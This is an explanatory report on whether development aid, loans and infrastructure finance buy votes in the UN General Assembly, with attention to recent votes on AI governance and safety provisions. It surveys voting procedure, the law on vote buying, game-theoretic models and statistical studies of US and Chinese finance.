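# Whether aid and infrastructure finance buy votes on international AI safety rules

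## How the United Nations votes on AI, and what vote buying means

Vote buying between states means giving, promising or withholding something of value to change how another government votes in an international body. The payment is usually public money, such as an aid grant, a cheap loan, or finance for a port or a power line. Governments have accused one another of it at the United Nations for decades, and economists and political scientists have searched voting records for signs of it. Since 2024, UN member states have also voted on artificial intelligence. Some of the texts contain safety provisions, which are clauses calling for testing, limits, disclosure or human oversight of AI, and many deal with access, training and funding for poorer countries. Nobody appears to have estimated yet whether aid changes votes on AI, so any answer must be inferred from votes on other subjects.

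International rules for AI could develop in three places. The first is the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states and adopts resolutions on AI. The second is the scientific panel and Global Dialogue that the Assembly set up in August 2025, according to a UN press release. The panel has 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue. The third is the standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, which write technical specifications for building and testing AI systems.

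### How a resolution passes

One or more states write a draft resolution and submit it. The Assembly sends most of its agenda to six Main Committees. A committee that approves a draft recommends it to the plenary, a meeting of the full Assembly, which takes the final decision. Each state has one vote at both stages, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's.

Under the UN's *Rules of Procedure*, most proposals need a simple majority of the members "present and voting". That phrase covers only states that vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. A few subjects, including peace and security, the budget and the admission of new members, need a two-thirds majority.

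In late November 2026, the UN's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. About two-fifths of the UN's members voted yes, which was enough to send the draft to the plenary, where it was due to be taken up in December. A tied draft fails in committee, so this one would have failed if eleven supporters had voted no instead, making the count 68 to 68, or if 22 had abstained, making it 57 to 57.

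A government that wants to defeat a text therefore gains something from persuading a supporter to abstain or stay away, though only half as much as from persuading it to vote no. Abstaining is also easier for the state under pressure. *Linking US Foreign Aid to UN Votes* (2018), a review of the 2016 record by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports signs that a number of aid recipients prefer to abstain or miss votes the United States has marked as important, perhaps to protect themselves from aid cuts.

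The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote, according to the UN's guide for organisers of student simulations. Any state can end consensus by asking for a vote, and any state can request a recorded vote, which publishes each country's choice. Such requests have become common. In December 2025, according to a UN summary, the European Union complained that states had called votes on almost all of one committee's texts that had previously passed by consensus. In March 2026, a resolution on International Coffee Day went to a recorded vote and passed by 150 to 1, with one abstention (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

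A recorded vote lets a vote buyer check that the seller delivered, which the secret ballot in UN elections does not. Consensus leaves no record of who gave way, and the bargaining happens earlier, over the wording. The UN's *Action Phase*, another part of the same guide, explains that a delegation that can block consensus can extract concessions for its assent, until the others lose patience, call a vote and withdraw what they conceded. Someone who wanted to weaken a safety provision might do better to spend money at this stage, because a sentence deleted during negotiations never comes to a vote and never enters the data that researchers use.

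Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, and a state that votes yes has no legal duty to comply. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists exceptions for the UN's own affairs, namely the regular budget, elections to the main councils, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members. An Assembly vote on AI cannot oblige a government or a company to test a model, but it can create a body and give it a mandate, as it did with the scientific panel. Any resolution that costs money must first go to the Assembly's budget committee.

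### Grants, loans and debt relief

Official development assistance (ODA) consists of grants and concessional loans (loans on easier terms than the market's) that governments give mainly for development. Other official flows are state loans and credits on terms close to the market's. They make up most Chinese lending abroad and finance much infrastructure.

*Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* (Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio, 2024) compares the terms on which African governments borrowed between 2000 and 2020.

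| Lender | Average interest rate | Average maturity plus grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral lenders | 0.93% | 36 years |
| Other governments (mainly the Paris Club) | 1.39% | 33 years |
| China | 3.12% | 22 years |
| Private creditors | 6.25% | 27 years |

By their count, 59% of the Chinese contracts were concessional, but those contracts accounted for only 39% of the money. Nearly 60% of the contracts went to transport, communications, power and water. Counting only Chinese ODA would miss most of the finance, but adding everything together would mix gifts with lending closer to ordinary banking.

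Debt relief and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are the two kinds of help that matter most to governments in financial trouble. In debt relief, a creditor writes off part of a debt or stretches out the payments. The Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, negotiates it jointly. Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence*, reviews research which found that China typically does not write down its loans in Africa, apart from small interest-free ones. The IMF lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency and asks for economic reforms in return. A borrower usually needs an IMF programme before creditor governments will agree to restructure what it owes them. The World Bank lends for development, partly on easier terms than the market offers. Governments own both institutions and vote in them roughly in proportion to their financial weight,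 so a large shareholder such as the United States can favour or disfavour a borrower without changing its own aid budget.

A donor can stop a grant next year, but a lender whose money has already gone into a railway has less to withhold, mainly new loans and easier repayment terms. The lender's leverage may be greatest when the borrower cannot repay.

### Measuring whether two states vote alike

The simplest measure of voting alignment is the share of votes on which two states made the same choice. The US State Department calls this share "voting coincidence" and calculates it in a report on UN votes that US law has required every year since the 1980s. The result depends heavily on how abstentions are counted. For example, if a state sided with the United States on three of ten recorded votes, opposed it on three and abstained on four, the result would be 50% with abstentions left out, 30%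 with them counted as opposition, and 70% with them counted as non-opposition.

Counting consensus texts can change a country's measured agreement with the United States more than the treatment of abstentions does. For years the State Department counted these texts as agreement with the United States. The Center for Global Development calculated that, by this method, essentially all US aid in 2016 went to countries that sided with Washington more than 70% of the time. With consensus texts removed and abstentions ignored, a considerable amount went to countries that sided with it just under half the time. Counting only the votes that the State Department lists as important, 14 out of 99 that year, changes the result again.

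The mix of resolutions put to a vote also affects the agreement score. Durif and colleagues found that African states agreed with China more on Middle Eastern, human rights, colonial and economic questions (an average score of 0.76) than on nuclear weapons and disarmament (0.64). In years when the Assembly votes more often on weapons, Africa appears to move away from China even if no government has changed its position.

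Political scientists developed the ideal point partly to deal with this. An ideal point is a state's position on a single scale, which a statistical model estimates from all its recorded votes in a session. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) introduced the standard version, whose scale reflects positions toward the US-led liberal order. The model gives each resolution a weight, β, and two cut-points. A state with ideal point θ has a score of βθ plus random noise. In the simplest reading, a score below the lower cut-point produces a no, one above the upper cut-point a yes, and one in between an abstention. Resolutions that return with the same content year after year anchor the scale, so that changes in the agenda are not mistaken for changes in a state's position.

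In the Assembly session that ended in 2020, the United States had an ideal point of 2.71 and China had one of -1.65, a distance of 4.36. The units have no natural meaning, but in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) the distance between two countries' ideal points ranges from 0, for identical positions, to about 5.4. The 26 low-income countries in Steinwand's data averaged about -0.5 over 1990 to 2020, much closer to China's 2020 position than to that of the United States.

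Steinwand points out that the name "ideal point" is misleading in one respect, because the model estimates how a state voted, which may differ from what its government wanted. If a donor buys ten of a state's votes, that state's ideal point moves toward the donor's even though its government's opinions have not changed. A single bought vote on AI might hardly shift the estimate, which is based on a whole session's votes.

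### What counts as vote buying

In the law review article *International Vote Buying*, Lockwood (2013) limits "vote buying" to exchanges of something valuable for a vote or decision that concerns the wider community of states. This excludes payments that diplomats pocket themselves, which are ordinary bribery. In one reported case, Iran gave the Solomon Islands $200,000 in 2008 for future General Assembly votes against Israel.

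Vote buying is usually hard to prove. In early 2003 the United States needed votes on the UN Security Council for a resolution on Iraq, and Angola, then a member, was asking Washington for help rebuilding after its civil war. Angola's ambassador told reporters that nobody was tying the request to Iraq, "but it is all happening at the same time". A White House spokesman denied any quid pro quo. Whether money bought a vote in a case like this depends on what Angola would have done without the money, which nobody can observe.

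A donor may also reward its friends, sending money to governments that already agree with it and would keep agreeing without the money. Moura, of the University of Essex, argues that under Xi Jinping China has offered more finance to the developing countries least aligned with the United States, as an inducement to keep them from aligning with it. This case falls between rewarding friends and buying votes. The finance goes to states whose positions were already distant from Washington's, but it is meant to stop them from moving closer, and a reward that a government has learned to expect works much like a promise.

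Cutting aid as punishment is ambiguous in the same way. A cut made after a hostile vote cannot change that vote, but it is an attempt to change later ones if the donor announced it beforehand or other governments are watching. In December 2017, President Trump said of aid recipients preparing to oppose the United States at the UN: "Let them vote against us; we'll save a lot." He was literally describing a saving, but most governments will have heard a threat. Successful threats are also hard to detect in aid figures, because the donor never has to make the cut.

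Side payments differ from vote buying because they are made openly. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, came with a public fund to help developing countries meet its obligations. The fund was worth $2.55 billion by the time Lockwood wrote. A payment made outside the treaty for an unrelated purpose comes closer to vote buying.

Finally, two governments may vote alike because they want the same thing. A developing country may support a text on access to AI computing power because it lacks computing power, and it would have voted the same way even if no sponsor had financed infrastructure there.

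When countries that receive more money from a donor vote with it more often, there are several possible explanations. The money may have changed the votes. The votes, or the friendship behind them, may have attracted the money, which researchers call reverse causality. Or something else, such as a colonial past or a similar political system, may explain both. Steinwand cites evidence that political alignment can come before the money: Chinese finance to African countries rose after they switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. Earlier research summarised by Durif and colleagues found that China's concessional aid follows political aims, including UN votes, while its commercial lending follows resources and trade. If so, reverse causality should be a bigger problem for grants and cheap loans than for commercial loans.

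One remedy is to look for changes in money or debt that are unrelated to the recipient's politics, and then see whether votes follow. Steinwand uses debt crises, arguing that their timing depends largely on the strength of the dollar and on US interest rates, which no debtor government controls. China sometimes quietly rescues borrowers and may choose the friendly ones, but Steinwand judges these rescues too small and infrequent to overturn the result. Durif and colleagues use the ratio of a country's Chinese debt to its GDP to isolate the effect of lending, assuming that the ratio affects votes only through loans. This assumption is harder to accept, because today's debt comes from past loans, which China may have granted to its friends.

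### Whether it is lawful

Many countries make it a crime to pay a citizen or a legislator for a vote. Lockwood's survey of international law found no general rule against states buying each other's votes. The UN Charter and the General Assembly's rules of procedure do not mention the practice. A 1970 Assembly declaration condemns economic coercion of other states, but it is not binding, and it is doubtful that an offer of money counts as coercion. The duty of good faith does not prohibit vote buying either, because the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that good faith creates no obligation where none already exists. The UN Convention against Corruption covers personal enrichment, not payments into a national treasury. Paying a member of the AI panel personally would probably count as personal enrichment, but paying the member's government would not.

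Before Lockwood, two legal scholars had written at length about whether states should be allowed to buy votes. Alexander Gillespie wants a ban because he considers vote buying a form of corruption that undermines democracy among states. Ofer Eldar would allow it because he thinks trading votes leads, on balance, to decisions that leave the world better off. He reasons that a state that cares little about an issue can sell its vote to one that cares a great deal, and that poor countries gain income.

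Lockwood finds both Gillespie's and Eldar's arguments incomplete. In Lockwood's view, Gillespie assumes that the international order works like a domestic democracy and overlooks the possible gains to poor states. Eldar considers only the outcomes of decisions, not their fairness or legitimacy, and assumes that good outcomes can be told from bad ones even when the voting states disagree. Lockwood adds that no group of states, rich or poor, has ever campaigned against vote buying.

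The case for banning vote buying depends largely on what kind of vote a state casts. Citizens may vote for selfish reasons, and the secret ballot protects them from buyers. Legislators vote in public and are supposed to act for others. Judges must follow the law and give reasons. If an Assembly vote on AI only records what each government wants, selling it is hard to distinguish from the rest of diplomacy, and Eldar's case is strong. If governments are meant to judge whether a safety provision is sound, payment corrupts that judgement, and the case for a ban is much stronger.

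## What a vote should cost in theory

A government that receives an offer for its vote will compare the money with what the vote would cost it. It should follow the donor when

p × B > C

Here B is the money that depends on the vote, p is the chance that the donor carries out its promise or threat, and C is the cost to the government of voting as the donor wants. If a donor offers $20 million and the government sees an even chance of receiving it, the offer is worth $10 million. The government should accept if the vote would cost it less than that. If the donor instead threatens to cut aid, B is the aid the government would lose.

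p can be low. *Playing Hard to Get* (Luongo 2024) notes that donors often struggle to make threats believable, because they want to stay on good terms with the recipient or because a rival donor is present. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) reports that the United States cut off $70 million of yearly aid to Yemen after Yemen opposed the Security Council resolution that authorised the first Gulf War. Yet Chile resisted American pressure before the 2003 Iraq war and signed a trade agreement with Washington the same year. Carter and Stone (2010) estimate that the credibility of US aid linkages varies with a recipient's type of government and level of development.

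The cost of the vote, C, has two parts:

C = q × H + E

H is the harm that the state suffers if the proposal passes. q is the chance that the state's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes whether the proposal passes. The vote affects H only in that case. E is the embarrassment of casting the vote, such as criticism at home, anger among allies or a bad conscience. A government bears E even when its vote changes nothing.

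In a large assembly q, the chance that one vote is decisive, is usually tiny. The Russian draft on AI governance passed its committee by 22 votes, so no single state could have changed the result. If a text would cost a country $100 million and the country's vote has a one in a thousand chance of being decisive, the expected harm from voting yes is only $100,000. The government might reasonably sell its vote for little more than that, even though the text would hurt it badly. If every government reasons this way, the text passes.

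### Paying only for the deciding vote

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed how far a buyer can exploit this. Imagine five states voting yes or no by simple majority on a text that would cost each of them 10 (in millions of dollars, say). None of them wants it, and there is no embarrassment in voting either way. A donor that wants the text to pass promises each state 1 for a yes vote, plus another 10 if that vote turns out to be pivotal. Each state then faces these payoffs:

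| Other states voting yes | If this state votes no | If this state votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Text fails: 0 | Text fails, state collects 1: +1 |
| Two | Text fails: 0 | Text passes, state loses 10 and collects 11: +1 |
| Three or four | Text passes: −10 | Text passes, state loses 10 and collects 1: −9 |

Each state is better off by 1 if it votes yes, whatever the others do. All five therefore vote yes. The text would have passed even if any one of them had voted no, so no vote is pivotal and the donor never pays the large bonus. It pays 5 in total, while the states together lose 50. A promise of a penny would work as well as a promise of 1, so the donor can win for almost nothing. If one state alone decided the outcome, the donor would have to pay it at least 10.

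A non-binding agreement to vote no wouldn't protect the five states, because each would still do better by voting yes. They could protect themselves with an enforceable agreement, such as a bloc whose members fine each other for defecting. Dal Bó's 2004 working paper suggests that political parties in legislatures partly serve this purpose. A unanimity rule also protects the states, because every vote is then pivotal and the donor must compensate all five in full, at a cost of 50.

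The states must also trust the donor to pay 11 to each yes voter, or 33 in all, if exactly three vote yes. Diplomats may find it hard to promise a loan whose size depends on the final count. If the donor instead offers a fixed sum for each yes vote, it must cover the full loss of three states, and the price rises from almost nothing to about 30. Dal Bó notes that a donor can no longer buy the vote for free once several buyers can make offers, though this may still be possible if a second buyer faces a cost to enter the contest.

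The trick works only on the harm from the outcome. A donor can reassure a state that its vote will make no difference, but the state still has to explain the vote at home. If each state suffers embarrassment E from voting yes, a donor needs to spend the lesser of two amounts:

- N × E, which covers the embarrassment of all N states and adds a promise to cover H for any pivotal vote
- M × (H + E), which covers both costs for a bare majority of M states

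With five states, H = 10 and E = 4, the first option costs 20 and the second 42, so the donor chooses the first. For a non-binding text, H may be close to zero. If H = 0 and E = 4, the cheapest plan is to compensate three states for their embarrassment, which costs 12. The donor therefore pays more to pass this harmless text than to pass the damaging one that carried no embarrassment.

Governments probably feel little embarrassment over an obscure resolution, so the price of a non-binding vote on AI could still be low. E can even be negative, when people at home applaud a vote for a bad proposal. Dal Bó also points out that a buyer can pay the public instead of its representatives. Citizens who know that a vote brought them a public project have less reason to punish their representatives for it. By the same reasoning, a foreign donor may lower E by financing a road or a power line, which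 a confidential loan to the treasury would not do.

### Buying votes against a rival

Dal Bó's basic example has one buyer. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who want opposite results. The first makes its offers, then the second has a last chance to break up the first buyer's coalition. States in this model care about how they vote, not about whether the text passes, so the model suits non-binding resolutions fairly well.

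This example again has five states, all indifferent, and a rival willing to spend up to 12 to defeat the text. If the first buyer pays three states, the rival needs to win back one, so the buyer must offer each one 12. If it pays four, the rival must win back two, so 6 each is enough. If it pays all five, the rival must win back three, so 4 each is enough. The last two columns repeat the calculation for states that are mildly opposed to the text and each need an extra 5 to vote for it.

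| States paid | States the rival must win back | Price each, if indifferent | Total | Price each, if mildly opposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 36 | 17 | 51 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 44 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 9 | 45 |

Buying every state is cheapest when states are indifferent. When they are mildly opposed, the buyer must also compensate each extra state for its reluctance, so buying four states becomes slightly cheaper than buying five. If all 193 UN members are indifferent and vote yes or no, then by the same arithmetic a bare majority of 97 costs 97 times the rival's budget, while the whole membership costs about twice that budget.

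A lopsided vote is therefore no evidence that nobody paid. In this example, the rival spends nothing because the first buyer has already made an attack pointless, so a study of the rival's aid alone would miss the contest. If the first buyer can't afford a safe coalition, it gives up, and the rival pays only what it needs to keep a majority on its side.

*Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) works out when a bare majority is the cheapest to buy and identifies an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for this. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder accept the correction and restore their result by assuming that the winner does not pay every member of its coalition. The working paper *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds that buying more than a bare majority can be cheaper even when there is no rival buyer. In its three-voter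 example, buying two votes costs 2 and buying all three costs about 0.9, because a voter whose vote is less likely to matter accepts a smaller bribe.

A more serious objection is that the model has buyers take turns, which nothing obliges two governments to do. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the model both ways, with students in Zurich as the buyers and a computer casting the votes. When buyers took turns, they often bought more votes than they needed, and the coalitions mostly grew and shrank as the theory predicts, though the exact number and size of the bribes did not match. In one expensive case, where the first buyer should have won by paying six of seven voters, about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. When both buyers moved at once, behaviour varied more and the model predicted it less well.

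The side that wants change should also spend less if both sides make their offers at the same time. In Fehrler and Schneider's smallest case, with three nearly indifferent voters and a rival willing to spend 2, that side must spend 5 if the rival moves last. If they move together, its calculated average spending is 2.25, with a small risk of losing. At the UN, the sponsor of a draft usually reveals its position first, which fits the turn-taking version better, but lobbying continues until the vote and either side can return with a better offer.

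### Two donors and one recipient

Economists use the term "common agency" when several parties try to influence the same decision-maker. In Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), each party offers a menu of payments, one for each action the decision-maker might take. A state in the General Assembly has at least three possible actions, since it can vote yes, vote no or abstain.

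Suppose donor A wants the recipient to vote yes, donor B wants it to vote no, and the recipient does not care which way it votes. The figures below are invented, but the offers are an equilibrium, meaning neither donor could gain by changing its own.

| Recipient's action | Worth to A | Worth to B | A offers | B offers | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Abstain | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
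| No | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The recipient earns 4 whatever it does. In this equilibrium it abstains, because abstention has the highest combined value for the two donors (12). Both donors pay it, but it appears neutral in the voting record. If abstention were impossible, A would have to outbid B's 6 to get a yes, and the recipient would collect about 6. The price of a vote depends on how much the losing donor cares about the outcome. A recipient courted by only one donor has much less bargaining power.

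Bernheim and Whinston show that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of this kind leads to the action that is efficient for the donors and the recipient. The calculation leaves out other countries that would live with the resulting rule. The result also assumes that everyone knows what each action is worth to the others. Bernheim and Whinston's companion paper, *Common Agency* (1986), shows that rivals who act separately reach an efficient choice only under a stricter condition.

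### Why a friend might feign neutrality

A donor that knows every state's position should not pay its firmest supporters, who will vote its way without payment. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, found that the largest bribes go to legislators who are slightly opposed to a proposal, while strong opponents cost too much to win over. A firm supporter would therefore receive more if it appeared slightly opposed.

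Luongo turns this into a signalling model, in which a government signals its views, truthfully or not, before the donor makes an offer. The donor knows what share of governments is friendly but not which ones. A government that misrepresents its views suffers for it at home. The donor then offers aid on condition that the government adopts the donor's preferred policy.

Suppose the policy is worth 10 to the donor, an unfriendly government needs 4 to adopt it, and a friendly one loses 1 by pretending to be unfriendly. Half of all governments are friendly. If every friendly government pretends, a donor that pays 4 to each government that appears unfriendly gains 6 per government. A donor that refuses to pay gets the policy only from the friendly half, for an average gain of 5 per government. The donor therefore pays, and the friendly governments collect 4 each for adopting a policy they would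 have adopted anyway.

If 80% of governments are friendly, refusing is worth 8, and the donor would stop paying if all the friendly ones pretended to be reluctant. In the resulting mixture, friendly governments pretend three times in eight, and the donor pays a government that looks reluctant one time in four. If pretending costs more than 4, friendly governments tell the truth.

Luongo argues that the General Assembly suits this sort of pretence because its votes seldom have consequences. A diplomat from Tuvalu once described the country's aim there to an American counterpart: "We are here to seek assistance." Greece's prime minister George Papandreou, by contrast, had to step aside in 2011 after his proposal for a referendum on a bailout caused a severe backlash inside the government. South Africa and Vietnam abstained on the 2022 resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Luongo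 sees these abstentions as possible examples of strategic distance, though both countries may have had other reasons, including oil and arms.

In Luongo's data, poor US allies that abstained or missed more votes later received more aid from the United States and from international institutions that it dominates. This correlation controls for other observable differences, but an unmeasured cause could still explain it. It complicates the Center for Global Development's suggestion that recipients abstain on important votes to avoid aid cuts, because an abstention may instead be a request for money, and the voting record looks the same in both cases. If Luongo is right, ideal points also understate how close some recipients are to their main donor.

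### Whether the trade can benefit everyone

Eldar's case for allowing vote trading covers both payments and logrolling, in which two states swap votes on different issues. The case depends on the kind of decision. At the World Trade Organization, for example, states may pursue their own interests, but in certain decisions of the Security Council and the General Assembly they have a duty to consider the common good.

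When states are free to follow their own interests, Eldar worries mainly that they will be pressured to sell their votes too cheaply. A state that expects the others to sell may accept a poor price, because if it refused it would be on the losing side and get no payment. This resembles Dal Bó's example, and Eldar thinks it happens only when the sellers cannot coordinate and no other buyer is bidding. The same pressure can be useful when a few states demand an excessive payment and block a rule that would help nearly everyone.

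Where states owe a duty to the common good, Eldar asks whether the resulting decision was better than what would have happened without the deal. A buyer can improve matters by paying governments that would otherwise have blocked a sound decision. In Eldar's example of a useful swap, from 1994, the United States apparently supported a UN resolution on Russian peacekeepers in Georgia, and Russia stopped opposing an American-led intervention in Haiti. Both operations came under some UN supervision, which Eldar thinks was better than intervention without it. On this reasoning, a government could also use aid to get an AI safety provision adopted.

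The main objection is that a vote affects states outside the deal. Suppose a text is worth 5 to a donor and leaves each of eleven states worse off by 1. If the donor buys the deciding vote from one of them for 3, buyer and seller each gain 2, but the other ten lose a total of 10. Eldar replies that such losses need not exceed the gains on average. Dal Bó's result is less reassuring, because the text passes no matter how small the donor's gain or how large the states' losses.

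Eldar also accepts that a ruling elite may keep the payment while the public suffers the consequences, that nobody can measure the common good precisely, and that the reported deals may be unrepresentative. Eldar's favourable verdict on the Security Council rests partly on a belief that the United States, the usual buyer, tends to want good outcomes.

### Non-binding texts, binding rules and secret ballots

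In Dal Bó's model, buying votes on a non-binding text costs about what it takes to compensate a bare majority of states for their embarrassment. Groseclose and Snyder's model predicts large coalitions that are cheap to buy, if the rival buyer cares little and few states are strongly opposed. When two donors care about the vote, common agency theory suggests that small payments and abstentions are likely. Governments should also feign neutrality most often on non-binding texts, because they lose little by it. Eldar expects bought votes on such texts to do only limited harm. More is at stake when a text sets up a body, as with the AI panel.

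A binding rule does more harm than a nonbinding one to states that dislike it, and rival buyers will spend more on it. Simple offers of payment for a vote then become expensive, and a buyer facing a determined rival has to pay a wide coalition or give up. A single unopposed buyer might still win cheaply if it could pay extra for pivotal votes, so competition between donors offers some protection. Governments will probably also bluff less, because people at home are more likely to notice. If the rule needs consensus, its supporters must win over every reluctant state, but an opponent may need to pay only one state to block it.

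Under a secret ballot, the donor can still pay according to the result, but in the five-state example that raises the price from almost nothing to about 30. Secrecy does less to prevent vote buying where embarrassment was the main obstacle, because it hides the vote from critics at home as well as from the buyer. Yet Eldar describes vote trading as the norm in the General Assembly's secret elections, where states usually exchange a vote for a Security Council seat for several votes in other elections. Governments that expect to need each other again may keep such bargains even though they cannot check how the others voted.

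## Statistical studies of Western aid and General Assembly votes

Most research on vote buying in the General Assembly concerns the United States, partly because Congress once tied aid to votes by law. By the early 1980s the United States was losing most contested votes there. Jeane Kirkpatrick, then the American ambassador to the UN, argued that other governments saw no connection between their votes and their other dealings with Washington. In November 1983 Congress ordered the State Department to report each year on how every UN member voted. It also restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed the United States.

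Officials applied the restriction erratically, according to *Use U.S. Aid to Increase Support in the United Nations* (Schaefer and Kim, 2024). The paper was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants votes to count for more in aid decisions. Congress repealed the restriction in 1990. The law that remains, the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress on voting practices at United Nations*, requires the report but doesn't tell officials to cut anyone's aid. Several of the studies below describe the restriction as if it had stayed in force.

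The same law defines important votes as those that directly affected important American interests and "on which the United States lobbied extensively", so they are the natural place to look for bought votes. But the list is published after the year's voting is over, so officials can know the result of a vote when they decide whether to include it. The list also covers a narrow range of subjects. By the Center for Global Development's count, 30 of the 59 important votes between 2012 and 2016 concerned either Israel and the Palestinians or weapons of mass destruction.

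Congress has since encouraged linking aid to UN votes but has not restored the link. Five spending laws passed between 1996 and 2000 required the State Department to list each country's support for the United States alongside the aid it received. In 2016 Congress made it American policy to "strongly consider" a country's UN votes before making any agreement with it.

### Why the early studies disagreed

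Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, trace research on aid and votes back to the 1960s, when Alker found a connection between American aid and votes on admitting Communist China to the UN. Wittkopf (1973), Rai (1980) and Wang (1999) also found associations between aid and votes. Kegley and Hook (1991) tested whether the linkage law had changed how countries voted and found little evidence that it had.

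These researchers disagree partly because they looked at different votes. Carter and Stone (2014) point out in *Democracy and Multilateralism* that most early work did not separate important votes from ordinary ones. Wittkopf focused on votes that divided the United States from the Soviet Union, while Wang used the State Department's list of important votes.

Another reason is that a donor can use aid either to reward states that have voted with it or to win over states that have voted against it, and these uses have opposite effects on the correlation between aid and votes. If a donor gives an extra $20 million to a friendly state as a reward and an extra $20 million to a hostile one as an inducement, aid rises equally for both. A simple comparison of aid and votes then shows no relationship, even though the donor spent all $40 million on influence.

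### Budget support and untied grants

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006) split aid into types to get a clearer answer. Their paper, *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and appeared in a journal in 2008. The kinds of American aid that stood out as leading recipients to vote with the United States were general budget support, which goes straight into the recipient's treasury, and untied grants, which the recipient can spend without having to buy from American firms.

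This makes sense if governments sell votes according to how useful the money is to them. A finance minister can use budget support for salaries or debt payments, but a grant for a particular clinic only pays for the clinic. A dollar of infrastructure finance might therefore buy less voting support than a dollar of budget support, especially if the lender's own contractors do the building. But a visible road might also make an unpopular vote easier to defend at home, and Dreher and colleagues' results cannot show which effect is larger for Chinese-style project lending.

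To deal with reverse causality, research on Western aid has used an instrumental variable, the technique that Durif and colleagues applied to Chinese debt. Carter and Stone credit this approach with resolving some ambiguities in earlier work. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the variable affects votes only through aid, which is hard to test.

Dreher and colleagues also repeated the analysis for the other members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies that includes Japan, Germany and France. They found no comparable pattern. If donors simply gave more aid to friendly countries, French or Japanese aid should probably have shown something similar, so this result strengthens the case that the United States was doing something different. It also means that the evidence for Western vote buying in the Assembly is mostly about the United States.

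### Loans from the IMF and World Bank

The other G7 countries may still have influence through institutions they own jointly with the United States. Dreher and Sturm (2006), in *Do IMF and World Bank Influence Voting in the UN General Assembly?*, studied 188 countries from 1970 to 2002, and later extended the data to 2008. Countries voted more often with the average G7 member if they had larger World Bank loans on near-market terms, near-market IMF programmes, or World Bank adjustment projects, which lend money in return for economic reforms. In comparisons with the United States alone, the World Bank's near-market loans still had a significant effect but IMF loans did not.

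The correlation Dreher and Sturm found may partly reflect reverse causality, with votes influencing lending. Carter and Stone cite Thacker (1999), which found that countries whose voting moved closer to that of the United States became more likely to receive IMF loans. The Center for Global Development cites similar findings for the World Bank and important votes.

### Whether aid goes to friends or to waverers

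Drawing on research on lobbying in Congress, Woo and Chung (2018) expected the United States to use aid as an inducement and spend more on countries that disagreed with it. According to Chiou and colleagues, Woo and Chung found that countries whose voting moved away from the United States after the Cold War tended to receive more American aid, and that the increases went mostly to countries that had voted with it least in the previous year. They expected no such pattern during the Cold War, when the two blocs were competing.

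One study used events in the Middle East to separate cause from effect. Chiou and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the United States may reward, punish and offer inducements at the same time, and a single equation for aid cannot separate the three. The study's result also fits Luongo's theory that friendly governments feign neutrality to attract money.

The economist Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, found the opposite relationship. In a study of 93 developing countries between 2000 and 2016, an increase of 0.01 in voting alignment with the United States, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about 1% more aid the following year, or about $8 million for the average country. Kamanga compared each country with itself over time and accounted for worldwide changes from year to year. The aid figures include grants and loans from all members of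 the Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly Western donors, so they are weak evidence about American decisions alone.

The estimate is imprecise, and Kamanga's standard error implies that the true figure could lie anywhere between almost nothing and about 2%. Alignment on important votes had a smaller effect on total aid, about 0.2% for each 0.01, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kamanga attributes this to other large donors, which usually vote with the United States on ordinary questions but less often on the ones Washington marks as important, and so have little reason to reward support on those. That is plausible, but the margins of error for the two estimates overlap heavily, so the difference could be due to chance.

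Woo and Chung studied American aid and Kamanga studied many donors, so both findings can be true. Both studies mainly estimate how aid responds to votes, and neither shows that a government changed its vote because of the money.

### Threats to democracies

Carter and Stone tried to estimate both sides of the exchange, aid and votes, together. On important votes, democracies supported the American position 41% of the time and other countries 29%. Carter and Stone argue that democracies in the developing world back Washington more often than autocracies do because they have better reason to believe its threats and promises, even though they disagree with it more.

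The reason is American domestic politics. An autocracy usually receives American aid because it is strategically important, as Egypt was under Hosni Mubarak, and cutting the aid might bring down a useful government. Giving a dictator more money is also unpopular in Congress. Officials can raise or lower aid to a democracy more freely, so in the earlier inequality, p, the chance that the donor does what it says, is higher when the recipient is a democracy.

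The study covers 14,337 votes by 136 countries, matched with the aid that followed between 1985 and 2001. It forecasts how much American aid each country will receive each year from the amount already committed, the previous year's payments and fixed differences between countries. Payments that fell below the forecast by more than its 95% margin of error count as punishments, and payments that exceeded it by more than that margin count as rewards. Only 3% of the observations are punishments and 2.4% are rewards.

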